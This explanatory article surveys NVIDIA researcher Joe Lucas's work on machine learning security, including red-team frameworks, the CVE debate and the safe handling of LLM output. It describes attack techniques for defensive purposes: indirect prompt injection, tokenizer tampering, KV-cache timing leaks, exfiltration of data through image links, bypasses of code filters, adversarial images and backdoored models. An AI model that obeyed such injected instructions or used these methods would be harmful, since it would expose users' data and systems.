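# Joe Lucas on how machine learning security should mature

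## Who is Joe Lucas, and how does he picture the security of a machine learning system?

Machine learning security protects systems that learn from data against people who would steal them, manipulate them or use them to break into other systems. Joseph (Joe) Lucas is a principal offensive security researcher at NVIDIA, the American chip and software company, where he attacks systems to find their weaknesses. He belongs to the AI Red Team, a group of security professionals and data scientists who test NVIDIA's own AI products and development pipelines. He and his colleagues have argued in posts, talks and tools since 2022 that machine learning systems need ordinary software protections first, that programs should treat model output as untrusted, and that security testing should start while a model is still in development.

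Lucas is also a member of the Jupyter Security Council and the founder and chair of the NumFOCUS Security Committee, according to *Joseph Lucas*, his author page on NVIDIA's technical blog. Jupyter is a family of free tools for writing and running code in a browser, and many machine learning researchers use it daily. NumFOCUS is a charity that sponsors open-source scientific projects. It told those projects that the volunteer committee, formed in August 2023, would write security guidelines for them and recommend security services that the charity could provide. Lucas also helped design and host a hacking competition that the AI Village, a community of data scientists and hackers, ran in 2022 around DEF CON 30, a large hacker conference. Before joining NVIDIA, he served in the US Army, at US Cyber Command and in the 101st Airborne Division, and then, according to PyData's *Joseph Lucas* (2022),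 worked on the red team of Amazon Web Services.

### The record and its signatures

Lucas wrote much of this material with other people, and some of it presents his team's views. NVIDIA's author pages list Rich Harang and Erick Galinkin as his co-authors on NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025. A week later, he published a post of practical advice with Harang, Galinkin, Daniel Teixeira, Kai Greshake and Leon Derczynski.

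Three earlier posts present their contents as the work of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, so the team is the safest author to credit. The first is *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments*, the second is a 2023 study in which the team scanned code from the data science competition site Kaggle, and the third is *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*. Lucas clearly contributed a lot to the first two. He keeps the code for *jupysec*, the Jupyter checking tool, in his own GitHub account, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists him as the owner of lintML, the tool that reproduces the Kaggle study.

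The top post on Lucas's NVIDIA author page, *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, is from January 2026, but he has published elsewhere since. In *Jupyter Security Sprint March 31st*, posted on March 20, 2026, Lucas (2026) invited maintainers to Berkeley to try security tools on Jupyter's own code. He wrote that AI was bringing maintainers an unprecedented volume of contributions and security reports. In 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint*, Jenny Wong thanks him in particular for leading and organizing the event.

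| Date | Work | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Talk on what an intruder can do inside Jupyter | Lucas |
| Early 2023 | Post presenting jupysec | NVIDIA's AI Red Team |
| June 2023 | Framework for assessing machine learning systems | Will Pearce and Lucas |
| 2023 | Conference slides on auditing Jupyter | Lucas |
| 2023 | Study of Kaggle code | NVIDIA's AI Red Team |
| June 2024 | Post on tampering with tokenizers | NVIDIA's AI Red Team |
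| July 2024 to April 2025 | Posts on detecting access to model files, isolating model-written code, and securing a language model's cache | Lucas |
| September 2025 | Post on CVEs and AI models | Lucas, Harang and Galinkin |
| October 2025 | Practical security advice for language models | Lucas, Harang, Galinkin, Teixeira, Greshake and Derczynski |
| January 2026 | Post on fooling models that read images | Lucas |
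| March 2026 | Call for the Jupyter security sprint | Lucas |

### Basic terms

A *machine learning (ML) system* is a model and the data, code, servers and processes that build and use it. A bank's fraud detector, for example, includes the payment records behind the model and the program that blocks a card when the score is high. A *threat model* is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what access they have and how they could use that access. For the fraud detector, it might describe a thief who can make small payments and watch which ones go through. *Application security* is the established practice of finding and preventing flaws in software, such as missing access checks or unsafe handling of input. A tester might change the customer number in a web address to see whether another customer's invoice appears. *Red teaming* means attacking a system with its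 owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. For example, a bank might hire people to break into its network.

A *large language model (LLM)* is trained on text and produces text, including computer code, in response to a prompt. A user who asks for a chart of last year's sales may get back a short Python program. *Prompt injection* is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. For instance, a job application might include white text on a white background instructing the recruiter's AI assistant to recommend the applicant. The application is *untrusted data*, meaning data that an attacker may have shaped, so a program must check or contain it before acting on it.

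An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. In the January 2026 post, Lucas gave a model a picture of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?" and adjusted the pixels in small steps. The unaltered picture produced "stop", but by the eighth of twenty steps the model favored "go".

*Remote code execution* is an attacker's ability to run chosen code on someone else's machine. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three AI libraries published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA allowed this if a victim simply loaded a model file with malicious metadata. *Pickle* is a common Python format for saving objects, including models. A pickle file holds instructions that a program runs to rebuild an object when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction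 that calls another function, such as one that sends away the user's passwords. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) quotes the warning in Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust."

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what the code running in it can reach. The sales chart program could run in a sandbox that has the sales figures but no network connection. A *CVE* is an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. Flaws in TensorFlow, a popular framework for building models, have CVEs.

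### The 2023 framework

*NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, which NVIDIA published on June 14, 2023, describes how Pearce and Lucas (2023) and their team divide up the security of an ML system. Will Pearce had previously led the red team for Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group. They present red teaming as an interim measure until standards are in place and testing has matured, and as a small part of a working security program. Their framework is meant to serve the whole program. It puts every risk, technology and test on one map, so that someone who finds a problem can show which other parts of the system it affects.

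The top of the map is governance, risk and compliance, the part of a company that sets security requirements and checks that teams meet them. Pearce and Lucas want to bring three business risks to its attention. Technical risk is the chance that a flaw lets someone compromise an ML system or process. Reputational risk is the chance that a model's performance or behavior reflects badly on the organization. Compliance risk is the chance that the system breaks a rule, leading to fines or a weaker market position. They compare the categories to colored lenses on one light because a single event can involve all three. For example, a software flaw can lead to a breach that damages the company's reputation, and the law may then require the company to notify customers and pay a fine.

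Much of Lucas's later work builds on another point they make here. Even if ML had no vulnerabilities of its own, they write, people would still develop, store and deploy it on infrastructure that has to meet the company's security standards. An ML team that leaves a server open has therefore broken an existing rule.

The ML lifecycle is at the bottom of the map and has eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, model training, model evaluation, model deployment, system monitoring and end-of-life. Each phase depends on the one before it, and they often run on different, poorly matched systems, so a compromise in one phase is likely to affect others. For example, somebody who can alter the collected data can influence the trained model without access to the training server. Five of the eight phases come before deployment, so a company that tests only its finished product leaves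 the earlier phases unexamined.

Between the business risks and the lifecycle come four kinds of assessment. Reconnaissance is the search for what exists and how to reach it, for which Pearce and Lucas point to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogs of attackers' techniques. Technical vulnerabilities are the familiar flaws of software. Model vulnerabilities come mostly out of academic research, and the framework names five:

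- extraction, or copying a model by way of its answers;
- evasion, which uses adversarial examples;
- inversion, or reconstructing training data from the model;
- membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data;
- poisoning, or corrupting what the model learns from.

Harm and abuse covers malicious uses of a model, bias, and models that fit badly with the places where people use them.

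A company could assign reconnaissance and technical flaws to its existing security testers, model vulnerabilities to ML researchers, and harm and abuse to a responsible AI team. Pearce and Lucas prefer to put these people on the same team or on neighboring ones. They report that security testers then end up on academic papers and data scientists get credit for CVEs. They offer no measurement of this benefit, but one of their examples shows why joint work is useful. A careless developer passes an LLM's output to `exec` or `eval`, Python functions that run text as code. The attack needs both a prompt injection and missing input validation, and someone who studies only the model or only the software would see just one of them.

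### Barriers between phases and layers

The map also shows where to put barriers. One kind, which Pearce and Lucas call privilege tiering, gives each part of the pipeline only the access it needs, so an intruder in one part can't easily move into the next.

Pickle is their main example. Researchers may keep using it during development, but the company blocks pickle files everywhere else and requires production models to be in a format less prone to code execution, such as ONNX, which stores a model as a description of its calculations. If a researcher downloads a model in which an attacker has hidden a command, the command runs on the research machine and gives the attacker access to whatever that researcher could reach. Only the converted model can cross the barrier into production, which keeps the original file from running the command again on the production server, next to customers'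 data.

Converting a pickle file usually means loading it first, so the conversion has to happen on the research side or in a sandbox. The barrier contains remote code execution but doesn't protect against poisoning, because changing the file format doesn't change the model's learned numbers. If an attacker has trained the model to misbehave on a secret signal, the converted copy will misbehave too.

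Pearce and Lucas say that the rule is a compromise and that avoiding pickle altogether would be better. The compromise is realistic, since the team's Kaggle study found almost 5,000 imports of the pickle module and nine of ONNX. Lucas (2023) ended *Jupysec*, his slides for the German security conference Troopers, on the same difficulty, asking how to set reasonable security expectations without slowing people down much, especially early in research.

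Other barriers separate layers of infrastructure: the ML tools, the corporate network and the internet. Several common tools have weak access control or none. MLflow, which tracks experiments and models, requires no login by default, so anyone who starts an MLflow server exposes that machine to attack through malicious saved objects. People often start Jupyter servers with options that remove the login, and TensorBoard, which displays training progress, has no login at all. Pearce and Lucas ask teams to know this about TensorBoard and to set network rules so that only the right people can reach it, though they don't insist that it should have a login. If an intruder takes over one of these tools, the same rules can keep the damage from spreading to the rest of the company.

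### An altered model in an open bucket

Pearce and Lucas suggest practicing with the map through tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imagined incident. In one of their seven scenarios, somebody has left a cloud storage folder, or bucket, open to the public, and an outsider has changed some of the production models and other ML files in it. They ask, without giving answers, whether a technical vulnerability seems to be the cause, whether the incident affects any ML process, who is responsible for the models, and whether those people would know about a change.

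The cause is technical, a mistake in the bucket's permissions. An existing security team can find this kind of error by reconnaissance, and closing the bucket takes minutes. Such mistakes are common. In his Troopers slides, Lucas cites a Verizon figure that misconfiguration was behind 21% of error-related breaches in 2022.

The effect on the ML process depends on which file the intruder changed. A doctored pickle file lets the intruder execute code remotely on every server that loads it. Doctored model weights may produce wrong answers on chosen inputs, which the framework would class as a model vulnerability. The team's 2024 post describes a third possibility, editing the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers an LLM works with. In the tokenizer the team examined, "deny" is 9772 and "allow" is 3499. If an attacker changes the number for "deny" to 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized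 users" reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. This attack leaves the weights intact and runs no malicious code. A ban on pickle in production would have stopped the first attack but not the third.

The question about responsibility is therefore the hard one. The model's owners need to have kept a trusted record, outside the bucket, of what every file should contain, including the tokenizer. The tokenizer post recommends strict versioning, integrity checks while the system is running, and logs that record token numbers as well as text, since the text alone may look normal. If the bucket also held training data, the team has to check earlier stages of the lifecycle, because damaged data could affect the next model. By then the owners face all three business risks: a compromised system, customers who received bad answers, and possibly a legal duty to report exposed personal data.

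Pearce and Lucas say their methodology organizes behavior and processes but does not prescribe them. A company that adopts it still has to decide which tests to run first, how often to repeat them, and what result is bad enough to stop a release. They mention rating risks but provide no scale, and they do not rank the four kinds of assessment. In 2023 they gave model vulnerabilities their own column beside the technical ones. Two years later, Lucas, Harang and Galinkin argued that most of what people call model vulnerabilities belongs to the software around the models.

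## Are attacks on AI models really flaws in ordinary software?

Companies use the CVE catalog to learn which of their programs have known flaws and which versions to replace. By September 2025, people were proposing entries for AI models as well. In their NVIDIA post, Lucas, Harang and Galinkin argue that an entry should nearly always name the framework that loads the model or the application that uses it, because developers can fix something there. They describe a model as a mathematical system in a static file, which other software has to load and run.

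### The argument

The authors sort most proposed model CVEs into three categories. Some describe bugs in the software that wraps or serves a model, such as insecure session handling. These bugs can have CVEs, but under the software's name. Others describe supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or a poisoned dataset, which the authors would leave to supply chain controls. The rest describe models' statistical behavior, such as memorizing some training data, showing bias and making mistakes on adversarial examples. The authors don't count such behavior as a vulnerability and want application designers to plan for it.

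They offer two questions for judging a proposed entry. Has the model failed at its intended job, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it? They answer no to both in almost all cases. They don't say what should happen when the two answers differ.

Lucas, Harang and Galinkin mainly compare attacks on models to blind SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query. An attacker can add a condition, such as whether the administrator's password begins with "a". The site never displays the password, but the page might load normally if the condition is true and come back empty if it is false. Each request reveals one bit of information, and a script can send thousands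 of requests. The database returns the correct result for every query, so the flaw is in the website's code, which should have kept the visitor's text from changing the query. Lucas, Harang and Galinkin think attacks on models follow the same pattern, in which the model processes each input as it should but the application fails to control who sends what.

### Four attacks

Model extraction is much like an attack on a flaw in ordinary software. The attacker needs many answers from the model to train a copy, and the work is easier if the service also returns logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible output. The operator can limit queries and withhold the logits without changing the model. Stealing the model file is also a failure of access control. Lucas wrote a post on that problem, which NVIDIA lists as *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*. In security,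 a canary is a planted item that alerts its owner when somebody touches it, so it can reveal a thief who has got past the other defenses.

Attacks that use malicious pickle files also exploit ordinary software. The attacker's command runs because the loading software follows instructions in the file, whatever the model's numbers are. Cato Networks (2026), a security company, described two flaws that let a model file run code when somebody loads it. In one, NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building and adapting LLMs, silently removed a safety check. In the other, the check was broken. Repairing a loader protects its users from every malicious file that relies on the flaw, while a warning about one file would not.

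The comparison with SQL injection is weaker for adversarial examples. The authors mention a stop sign that a vision model reads as a speed limit sign after tiny changes to the image, and they blame the application for not detecting or limiting hostile inputs. They have a good reason to keep this weakness out of the catalog, because nearly every vision model has it and an entry for each would not help anyone choose between them. A web programmer can stop SQL injection by keeping the visitor's text separate from the query. But no known filter catches every adversarial image or every jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. An application can limit the harm from a wrong answer, but the model will still misread the sign.

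Training-data leakage, through membership inference or inversion, is the hardest case for the authors' argument. They again say that the model is behaving as expected, and they recommend query monitoring or differential privacy "at the system level". Differential privacy usually means adding noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. A developer who applies it this way produces a model with different weights, so the remedy changes the model itself, which the authors say is not at fault.

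### The edited tokenizer

The AI Red Team's work includes two attacks that don't change the model's weights. One is the tokenizer edit that turns "deny" into "allow". NVIDIA demonstrates it with the tokenizer for BERT, an older language model from Google. The instruction "deny all unauthorized users" normally becomes the six numbers 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The first and last mark the beginning and end of the instruction. After the edit, the second number is 3499, the number for "allow", and the others stay the same. The model can't correct the mistake, because it learned during training what each number means.

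A tokenizer should pair each string with its own number, but AutoTokenizer, a common tool for loading tokenizers, doesn't enforce this. "Allow" and "deny" can therefore both have the number 3499, with no word left at 9772. When the software turns 3499 back into text, it may print either word. An attacker can arrange the tokenizer file so that the printed text matches what the user typed, which makes the change harder to notice. The attack also works on the model's output. The model can correctly answer "deny" while the tokenizer prints "allow" for the program that acts on the answer.

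The attacker needs permission to change the file, either in the online repository or in the folder where the user's machine keeps a copy. A script in Jupyter's startup folder could make the change whenever someone opens a new notebook. An intruder could also change the file while a company is packaging its service, or point the software to a different folder. NVIDIA advises checking the file while the system is running because of that last route. The demonstration shows the changed numbers but not a model using them. It still supports the authors' view of where the fault lies, because all of these routes are ordinary failures to protect files.

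It also complicates their view of who needs a warning. NVIDIA notes that hundreds of derivative models may share one tokenizer. If someone tampered with the copy in a popular model's public repository, users would need to know which model and version to stop using. Fixing the repository's permissions would not repair copies they had already downloaded.

### The shared cache

The other attack exploits a way of making LLMs faster. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses to process later text. A server can store these in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, which lets it answer sooner. In NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* (2025), Lucas explains how this reuse can reveal one customer's request to another.

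Lucas gives the example of a travel assistant. The application puts the same 30 tokens of instructions at the start of every prompt, then adds the user's request, the date and a list of local events. User A asks, "Build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August." An attacker, User B, sends similar requests and times the replies. The reply for Orlando in June comes back faster than the one for Atlanta in June because the server has already processed the words up to "Orlando". The reply for Orlando in August is faster still because the whole sentence matches. User B learns from the timing where User A is going and when.

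User B can also learn things that User A never typed. If the application adds the date after each request, User B can type a guess, such as "Today's date is March 1st", at the end of the copied request. A fast reply suggests that somebody made the request on that day. The application still adds the real date to User B's prompt, but after the part that matched. The same method could expose more sensitive material if the application adds records that only certain users may see. Most caches discard the least recently used entries first, so a match also shows that someone used the text fairly recently.

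The signal is hard to detect because network delays vary, servers hold requests to process them in batches, and calls to outside tools take unpredictable amounts of time. User B's guesses also enter the cache, so a repeated guess will be fast whatever User A did. User B therefore can't average out the noise by repeating a guess without first pushing the old entries out of the cache. Lucas says the signal is most likely to be usable with short prompts, no tools and little traffic. He gives no timings of his own and refers readers to the paper *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

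His main remedy is to assemble the prompt in a different order:

1. the system's instructions;
2. an identifier for the user or session;
3. material from tools and databases;
4. the user's request, after the application has checked it.

The server can still reuse the instructions, which are the same for everyone. Each user's prompt then contains a different identifier, so nothing after it can match another user's prompt. The identifier should be hard to guess, should not reveal who the user is, and should change periodically. Operators can also give each customer a separate cache, or turn off this kind of caching where the data is sensitive, though this makes the service somewhat slower. Lucas also suggests watching for floods of nearly identical requests.

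This is the strongest example for the argument about CVEs. The same model leaks information on one server but not on another, so a warning about the model would lead users to look for the problem in the model rather than the server.

### Does "as designed" settle the matter?

The authors make one exception, for models deliberately poisoned to contain a backdoor, such as a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier mislabel any picture containing it. They accept that such a model may deserve a CVE, because the poisoned weights are a distinct thing that people can track. Even then, they think checks on the origin and authenticity of data will often work better.

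The exception is sensible, but it weakens their general rule. A backdoored classifier also applies its parameters as trained, and it does the same kind of calculation as a healthy model with different learned numbers. The warning is justified because one identifiable file is dangerous in a way that other models are not, which is the point of their second question. Accidental faults can meet that condition too. Suppose a hospital publishes a model that outputs the records of forty patients when somebody types their names. Nobody poisoned it, and other models don't contain those records. People can query the downloaded file on their own machines as often as they like, so the hospital can't rely on query monitoring. It needs to withdraw that version and tell everyone who has it.

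The CVE Program also allows intended behavior to count as a vulnerability. It authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them software suppliers, to assign the identifiers. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), CNAs should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though a developer chose them. They may also count a technology that has become unsafe over time. One of the rules' examples is CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm that produces short fingerprints of files. MD5 still calculates what its designer intended, but attackers can now make two files with the same fingerprint.

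Lucas, Harang and Galinkin also write that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE Program uses separate fixes to decide whether two problems need separate identifiers, but it tells CNAs to assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available. A flaw in a model therefore shouldn't be excluded just because it has no fix. Users may need the warning more when there is no fix, since their only protection may be to stop using the product.

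Other rules support the authors' view. Under one, CNAs should generally not count ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or protection as vulnerabilities, which describes many jailbreaks. Another covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers the shared problem. SQL injection belongs under the first part of this rule because careful programmers can use a database safely. Attacks on models belong there too if a careful developer can build a safe application around a model that attackers can fool. That may be possible for a program that sorts holiday photos but not for a car that has to recognize stop signs.

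### The case for tracking model flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in March 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want outside researchers to file standardized reports of AI flaws, and AI companies to accept a wide range of reports and protect the researchers from legal action. They also want a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others. Lucas, Harang and Galinkin of NVIDIA draw nearly the opposite conclusion from such overlap, which they see as a reason to keep a weakness out of the catalog.

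The two positions can be compatible if the reports go somewhere other than the CVE catalog. A separate register could record that a particular model leaks certain data, or that a new kind of jailbreak works on six products, without classifying either as a software vulnerability. The NVIDIA authors recommend supply chain checks, access controls and monitoring, but don't propose such a register. Their measures protect the organization that sets them up, but other users of the same model don't learn from them what that organization has found.

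Some people want the existing catalog to cover AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into trusted systems such as the CVE Program. The company sells security products and would benefit from more demand for them. NVIDIA also has an interest because it releases models, but it releases frameworks such as NeMo too, and those would remain subject to CVEs.

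According to StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which backs the CVE Program, has suggested that AI engineers use something like the CVE system for models. StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, calls this a bad recommendation. It objects that CVEs already create a lot of noise and that AI systems don't always give the same output for the same input. The complaint about noise is the more serious one. The second objection is weak because ordinary programs also have intermittent bugs, and a report on a model can state how often an attack succeeded.

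### The CVE Program's position in late 2026

The program's own specialists disagreed at first. In January 2025, its AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that a survey of members about which AI problems deserved CVEs had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October 1, five days after the NVIDIA post appeared, the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI, which concentrated on prompt injection and flaws in loading saved models. According to the CVE Board minutes for that day, the group thought most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. That view is close to what Lucas, Harang and Galinkin had argued, though it allows for exceptions.

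The binding rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, contain no separate test for model weights. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must not use the type of technology, including AI and machine learning, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE. They may count a product modified to be malicious, such as one with a backdoor, as a vulnerability. Both provisions were already in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The authors' exception for poisoned weights therefore resembles an existing rule for software, which might also cover a tampered tokenizer. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the CVE. These rules would conflict with a strict ban on entries for models, but not with a presumption that the flaw is in the application.

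In practice, many vulnerability records name applications. The database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, links 29 records to the prompt injection page of the *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a list of types of software flaw. The newest, from November 2026, concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant reveals its hidden instructions when a logged-in user tells it to ignore its rules. The record names the application and its affected versions, as the NVIDIA authors would want.

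Companies that offer models over the internet have defined vulnerabilities more narrowly. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally doesn't assign CVEs for flaws on its own servers, so even an ordinary software bug there may never appear in the catalog. If OpenAI or another supplier declines to assign a CVE for a flaw that is already public, an organization higher up in the CVE program must decide whether it is a vulnerability.

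Since then, much of the program's attention has moved to bugs that AI finds in other software. At its forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) heard that a growing number of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, was making the workload hard to sustain. Galinkin spoke there about the uneven quality of AI-assisted reports. Another speaker, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, argued that the catalog exists to name flaws and that its growth is not a catastrophe. The program has also designed a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. The trial requires people to validate the findings, but it does not address flaws in the companies' own models.

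## What should an application do with a model's output?

If attacks on models mostly succeed through the surrounding software, developers have to decide what that software may do with a model's output. Lucas and his colleagues tell developers to treat the output as untrusted data whenever an attacker could have influenced anything the model read.

An LLM has no dependable way to separate instructions from data. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) explained that the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents all reach the model through the same input. One of his examples is a prompt to translate into German a sentence that tells the reader to give the square root of 144 instead of translating anything. A model may translate the sentence, answer "12", or do both.

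Harang therefore treats anyone who can get content into the prompt as a potential attacker. If a chatbot reads only its user's messages, only that user could attack it this way. If it also reads the user's email, so could anyone who knows the address. He advises developers to build each component that receives the model's output as if it were exposed to the open internet.

A year later, Harang and Becca Lynch, an offensive security researcher on the same NVIDIA team, described a "universal antipattern" in *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025). It has three steps: untrusted input enters a system, the input passes through a component that attackers can manipulate, and the result goes to a tool that acts on it. In one of their examples, a stranger's email instructs an office assistant to ask for a password whenever its user mentions payroll. The user then sees a request from a familiar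 assistant instead of a stranger. Lynch and Harang also warn that data stays untrusted once an attacker may have touched it, so a summary of that email is no safer than the original, even if the assistant saves it and reads it again next week.

### Three common findings

In October 2025, NVIDIA published the practical advice by Lucas and five colleagues. They list the three most significant weaknesses from the team's assessments of dozens of AI applications. They give no counts, so the ranking is based on their experience.

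The first weakness is running code that a model wrote. Developers often begin by passing the model's Python to `exec` or `eval` to draw a chart, and later do the same for calculations, database queries and data analysis. A prompt injection can make the model write malicious code, which the application then runs with its own access to files and passwords. The authors would rather not run generated code. They want the application to work out what the user needs from the model's answer, then choose from a fixed set of functions that the developer has approved. For a sales chart, the model might return only "bar chart" and "2025", and the developer's code would draw the chart. An application that has to run new code should do so in a sandbox.

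The second weakness is loose permissions in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Users may be able to read documents they shouldn't because someone set the wrong permissions at the source, because the application copied the documents through an account that can read everything, or because a change in permissions is slow to reach the copy. The fix is to check how the application gets its access and to enforce each user's permissions. In his 2024 slides, Harang notes that people are bad at maintaining permissions and that RAG systems are very good at search, so a forgotten salary file may turn up in an answer. He suggests using the RAG system to find such files, and removing messy sources until someone has cleaned them up.

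A filter that blocks forbidden topics can reveal what it is meant to hide. Harang imagines a company whose chatbot refuses to discuss a secret project. A user guesses at names, and the bot replies that it has no information about each one until a correct guess produces a refusal, which confirms that the project exists. Harang recommends keeping the project's documents away from the model instead.

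Outsiders may also be able to add documents, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. This is harder to fix because the product often needs outside content. An assistant can't summarize the day's email, for example, without reading what strangers sent. The six authors suggest letting users exclude external email or search it separately, and limit a search to their own documents or their organization's. For subjects such as personnel policy, a company can keep an authoritative collection that few people may edit.

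The third weakness is displaying links and images that can leak data. A browser automatically fetches an image from whatever address the page gives. If a prompt injection makes the model write an image address that contains part of the conversation, the browser sends that text to the attacker's server. A link works the same way but needs a click. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicized the technique in mid-2023, and the NVIDIA team was still finding the weakness two years later. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data through indirect prompt injection without any action by the user.

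The authors recommend a content security policy, a standard instruction that limits which sites the browser may load images from. They also want applications to strip active content from the output, and either to show a link's full address before opening it or to make people copy it by hand. As a last resort, they would turn off active content entirely. Lynch and Harang go further on links and would remove every one the model writes, using only links from fixed sources.

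### Running the code in the user's browser

Lucas had already proposed a way to run generated code more safely, in NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* in December 2024. He presented it at ShmooCon, a hacker conference, on January 11, 2025. The article and ShmooCon's abstract give the same reasons for it: controls inside the application are often too weak, and virtual machines take a lot of resources.

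Lucas wants to replace a design in which a user asks for a chart, the application adds context and sends the request to an LLM, and the LLM returns Python code. The application's server runs the code and sends back the chart, so any malicious code runs on a machine that serves every user.

Lucas changes where the code runs:

1. The application puts the model's code into a web page instead of running it.
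2. The page also loads Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, which is a compact instruction format that browsers can run.
3. The user's browser opens the page, and Pyodide downloads any libraries the code needs, such as the charting tool Plotly.
4. Pyodide runs the code inside the browser's sandbox, and the page displays the chart.

Running the model's code in a sandbox on each user's machine saves the company computing power, and the prompts barely need to change. Malicious code may fail because a library it needs is missing. If it runs, the sandbox keeps it away from the server and other users. The sandbox also helps when the model mistakenly writes harmful code, such as code that deletes files.

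Lucas considers text filters too weak for this job. A filter might block Python's `os` module, which can run system commands, but miss `subprocess`, which can too. Permitted libraries may also give access to the blocked functions. His team found this problem in PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables by having an LLM write Python. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the team used libraries loaded by the permitted ones to reach dangerous operations that PandasAI filtered out. The maintainers blocked the first demonstration in July 2024, but that November NVIDIA sent them another that still worked. The maintainers later offered an extension that runs the code in a container, an isolated environment on the same operating system.

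A virtual machine, which simulates a separate computer with its own operating system, gives much stronger protection than a filter. Lucas accepts this but objects to the computing power and engineering work it requires. But his team later recommended full virtualization for coding agents, which run commands on a developer's own machine. In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the team calls the overhead "frequently modest" compared with that of the LLM calls. The two positions fit different jobs, since a browser is enough for drawing a chart but a coding agent has to edit files and run programs that a web page can't reach.

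The browser method moves the remaining risk to the user. Lucas says the sandbox greatly limits the possible harm to the user's device, and the *Security Model* for panel-live, a similar tool, explains that Python in the browser can't read or write the computer's files. The code may still reach the web page, though. Pyodide's *Python API* says that Python code can, by default, import the page's global JavaScript scope, which holds the functions and data available to the page's own scripts. If the chart appears inside the main application, malicious code could read the conversation on the screen or send requests as the logged-in user.

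Lucas doesn't discuss this risk in the post. A developer can reduce it by putting the chart in a frame that the browser treats as a separate site and restricting which addresses the frame may contact. Blocking every address would stop Pyodide from downloading libraries, so the company would have to supply them itself.

Pyodide also depends on the browser for its isolation. Grist, a spreadsheet program, offered an option to run formulas from untrusted spreadsheets in Pyodide on Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Pyodide has no useful sandbox there, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-24002 pyodide sandbox option is insecure*. For server-side use, the independent developer Simon Willison has compiled MicroPython, a smaller version of Python, to WebAssembly. His package, described in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (2026), limits memory and processing so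 that an endless loop can't take down the application. He calls it an alpha release and recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk.

### The traffic light

A sandbox can limit the damage from harmful code, but it can't correct a harmful answer. Lucas's traffic-light experiment for NVIDIA in January 2026 examined wrong answers from PaliGemma 2, an openly available Google model that takes an image and a question and replies in text. The attacker could change the picture of the red light but not the question.

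In this test, the model always chose the next token with the highest logit, or raw score. Lucas calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the gap between the scores for "go" and "stop". He then nudged the pixels in the direction that favored "go" and repeated the process, a method called projected gradient descent. The gap converts directly into odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{go})}{P(\text{stop})}=e^{\,\text{score}_{\text{go}}-\text{score}_{\text{stop}}}$$

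| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | Odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 3.7 to 1 for "stop" |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 66 to 1 for "go" |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 730 to 1 for "go" |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | 2,500 to 1 for "go" |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 3,400 to 1 for "go" |

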